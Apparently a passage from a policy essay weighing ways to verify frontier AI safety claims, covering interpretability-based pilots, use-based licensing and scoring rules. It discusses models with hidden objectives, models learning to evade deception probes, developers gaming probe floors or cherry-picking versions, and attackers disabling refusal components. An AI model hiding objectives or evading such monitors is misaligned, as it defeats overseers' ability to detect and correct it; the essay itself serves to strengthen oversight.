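Their case for changing the law depends on a review of 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes. For each one, they compared the model access required for the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators routinely get. They coded each one green if evaluators had enough access, amber if a secure arrangement could close the gap, and red if nobody offered the necessary access at scale. Three were red and 16 were amber. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit was partly green, and a UN resolution received no code.

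Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, because it involves judging what access an evaluator should have. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. When they recoded the five most debatable amber entries as green for bounded claims, 17 of the 21 entries still had a gap for at least one type of claim.

The result depends heavily on what Seth and Sankarapu take each law to require. They give California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act the same access code, tests plus documents, but rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. SB 53 is red because they read it as requiring claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, whereas the law itself requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Their coding also predates the EU regulation of July 2026 that lets the Commission request a model's weights. The review is therefore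 good evidence that claims about hidden properties are hard to verify, but weaker evidence that these laws fail to achieve their aims.

### A pilot with three measurements

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to learn whether evaluators can verify more. A developer claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. An independent evaluator then tries to reproduce three internal results in a secure enclave and publishes the outcome, even if the attempt fails. Each result has a minimum that the developer and evaluator can't lower, even by agreement.

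| Internal result | What it should show | Floor | Invented application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model represents which requests it should refuse | AUROC of 0.95 | 0.97, passes |
| Ablation (disabling components) | Those components cause the refusals | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.1, fails |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The mechanism arose in safety training | Any positive change | Positive, passes |

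The evaluator would presumably report that it had partly reproduced the evidence. The pilot has no rule for turning that report into a licensing decision, and it doesn't cover monitoring after release.

The floors are less demanding than they look. If a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of request, an AUROC of 0.95 means it catches only half of the dangerous requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The applicant's probe, at 0.97, would catch 63%. If safety training had no effect on the third measurement, random error alone would produce a positive change about half the time.

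A more basic problem with the ablation floor is that the pilot doesn't specify how to measure the standard deviation. Suppose the evaluator measures refusals in batches of 100 requests. With a refusal rate of 99%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the applicant's effect of 1.1 standard deviations is a fall from 99% to about 97.9%. In batches of 200, the same fall would be about 1.56 standard deviations and would pass. Either way, the model still refuses nearly everything with the components disabled, so they can't be the main cause of its refusals. The pilot also requires refusals to fall below a threshold but doesn't specify the threshold.

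A large effect from ablation would not be clearly reassuring either. A model whose refusals depend on a few components is easier to sabotage, and Seth and Sankarapu warn that attackers could use the same techniques to find and disable them. A model with several overlapping mechanisms for refusing might be safer but still fail the ablation test.

The pilot also doesn't directly test the claims for which Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence necessary. It accepts only properties that an evaluator can check on a fixed set of examples, such as whether a model refuses a request. This excludes whether a model has a hidden objective. The pilot could show that internal results are reproducible, but evaluators would still have to find out whether similar results can rule out a hidden objective.

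Model size is another limit. Secure enclaves can already run probes and small-scale patching on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seth and Sankarapu regard full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights as aspirational, along with comparisons that need the model from before safety training. An outside evaluator therefore couldn't yet obtain two of the three results for a frontier model in the proposed way.

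Seth and Sankarapu list three developments over two to three years that would change their minds. Evaluators might routinely catch hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. The three internal results might prove no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones. Or oversight bodies might accept records of a developer's processes as sufficient proof for the claims the red laws involve. Any one of these would suggest the gap is temporary, and two would mean their proposal was misdirected.

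There is some evidence for the second. In the experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, asking a model whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well as using a probe. The third is a weaker reason to change one's mind, since officials can accept a record that proves very little.

### Licensing a use instead of a model

Konrad and colleagues value internal evidence, but they say that making it the decisive test for approval is an "open-box fallacy". A medical board lets a surgeon operate after examining their competence in a limited role, without needing a theory of how their brain makes decisions. Other institutions monitor results, hear complaints and can withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues would authorise AI in the same way, one use at a time.

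Permission to use a model for one task shouldn't extend automatically to a similar task, because models have uneven abilities. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a harder managerial problem correctly.

They require six properties. The use must have a defined domain, outsiders must be able to check the system's outputs, and somebody must monitor it after release. A named party must be accountable, the people affected must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each property scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

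VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

An application is therefore refused if any of its scores is zero. The invented application scores zero for monitoring, and probably for domain too because it asks for general release, so it is refused regardless of its probe and ablation results.

### From hospitals to catastrophes

This approach suits health care because a hospital knows what it wants a model for, mistakes usually affect one patient at a time, and staff can compare results and stop using the model. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon will not apply for permission. Whether they get help depends on the safeguards of the model and the service, regardless of which uses an authority has approved.

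A hidden objective would also be present in every approved use of the model. Regulators could separately approve the model for hospitals, banks and power stations without any of them examining this shared flaw. Withdrawing approval later works if the harm is gradual and somebody can still switch the model off, but it does little good after a catastrophe or once thieves have copied the weights.

The comparison with surgeons is weakest here, because a bad surgeon harms one patient after another and a hospital can notice the pattern. For jobs in which one person could cause a catastrophe, institutions investigate motives even though they can't inspect anyone's brain. Governments, for example, vet people who handle nuclear weapons for loyalty and stability as well as skill.

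Konrad and colleagues partly accept this. They say internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive objectives, and is necessary where it is the only reliable one. So they disagree with Seth and Sankarapu about hidden objectives less than the phrase "open-box fallacy" suggests. They also accept that nobody should use a system to make consequential decisions without human supervision in a domain where its outputs can't be checked. Applied to frontier models, that principle might rule out any general release until there is a reliable check for hidden objectives.

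The monitoring requirement applies to catastrophic risks with little change. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only during Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for wider use inside the company. The institute recommends gradual release and repeated authorisation.

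An authority could combine the two levels by licensing the model itself for a short list of catastrophic risks, while the regulators of medicine, finance and other fields license its uses. Barrett and colleagues illustrate what this would require with the example of a robot manufacturer that wants a frontier model to write its safety-critical code. The manufacturer would build its safety case on a "component" case for the model, which the developer would supply. Frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

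### Averages and minimums

An authority might prefer to add up the evidence, as under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. Suppose it gives the tests 40% of the weight, the probe 20%, the ablation and the training comparison 15% each, and the monitoring plan 10%. An item that meets its standard scores 100. The ablation scores 73 because its result of 1.1 is 73% of the required 1.5, and the monitoring plan scores 0. The invented application then gets 40 + 20 + 11 + 15 + 0 = 86 points.

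| Rule | Verdict | What decides it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Probably sent back | The reviewer's view of the gaps | A monitoring plan or a narrower release |
| Seth and Sankarapu's pilot | Partly reproduced, with no licensing decision | The ablation result | A larger effect, or larger batches |
| Konrad and colleagues' minimum | Refused | No monitoring and no defined use | Supplying everything that is missing |
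| Weighted average, pass mark 80 | Approved | High scores elsewhere | Different weights or a higher pass mark |

With equal weights, the same application would get 75 points and fail. Konrad and colleagues allow authorities to publish a weighted total, but never in place of the six separate scores.

Averaging is sometimes appropriate. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, in which each piece of evidence supports the whole claim alone, from complementary ones, in which each piece covers only part of it. If three laboratories each measure a model's refusal rate, averaging their results is more accurate than taking the lowest. The minimum rule suits complementary evidence, such as a probe and a monitoring plan, because even a perfect probe result before release can't reveal a jailbreak that users discover a month later.

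The minimum rule can also reject acceptable models. Suppose an authority sets ten requirements, and an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck. If these failures are independent, the authority will refuse about 40% of acceptable models. It should therefore keep the list short and require only evidence that no other evidence can replace.

The rule would also be strict by present standards. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing rules for AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and each of the five gets the lowest rating for at least one property. Medicine gets it for monitoring. A review of 692 AI devices approved by the FDA found that the documents for only 62 contained a prospective study of performance after approval. Even a strict rule can be easy to satisfy on paper. If a two-page monitoring plan scores the same as a system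 that detects failures within hours, developers will write plans instead of building such systems.

### Training for the probe

Developers who know the floors can train their models to meet them. A linear probe reads only one direction in the activations, so activations with 8,000 dimensions can change in 7,999 independent directions without affecting the score. Penalising a model whenever a deception probe raises an alarm might stop the deception, or it might move the signs of it into a direction that the probe doesn't read. The score improves in both cases. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models can learn to evade even probes that weren't used in their training.

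Seth and Sankarapu recognise the danger and hope that three different results will be harder to fake than one. But a developer could meet all three floors just by training the model to mark known dangerous requests internally and to refuse whenever the mark appears. The probe would find the mark, disabling it would stop the refusals, and the comparison would show that it arose in safety training. The model really would refuse those requests, but the results would not show what happens when an unfamiliar wording fails to trigger the mark, or reveal anything about a hidden objective.

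A developer can also get misleading results without training on the probe. Suppose it makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUROC of 0.93, and measures each with a typical random error of 0.01. Each version has about a 2% chance of scoring 0.95 or more, but the chance that at least one does is 37%. If the developer submits only that version, the authority sees a pass. The pilot guards against this by having the evaluator control the test examples, which works as long as the developer can't make repeated attempts.

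Training records can show whether a probe affected the model's rewards or the choice of version to release. This matters because a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target, a problem Anthropic discusses as "Goodharting" in its risk update for Mythos Preview. An authority could require every applicant to declare how it used internal measurements during development, and check the declaration against the records.

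The authority could also train its own probes after the developer submits the model, and keep them secret. Secret probes would conflict with the pilot, in which the evaluator follows the developer's published code so that others can check the work. The authority could use both, running the published probe to confirm that the developer reported its result correctly and the secret ones to test whether other probes give a similar result. If the invented applicant's probe scored 0.97 and the authority's own probes scored 0.70 on the same requests, it would have good reason to ask how the developer had trained the model.
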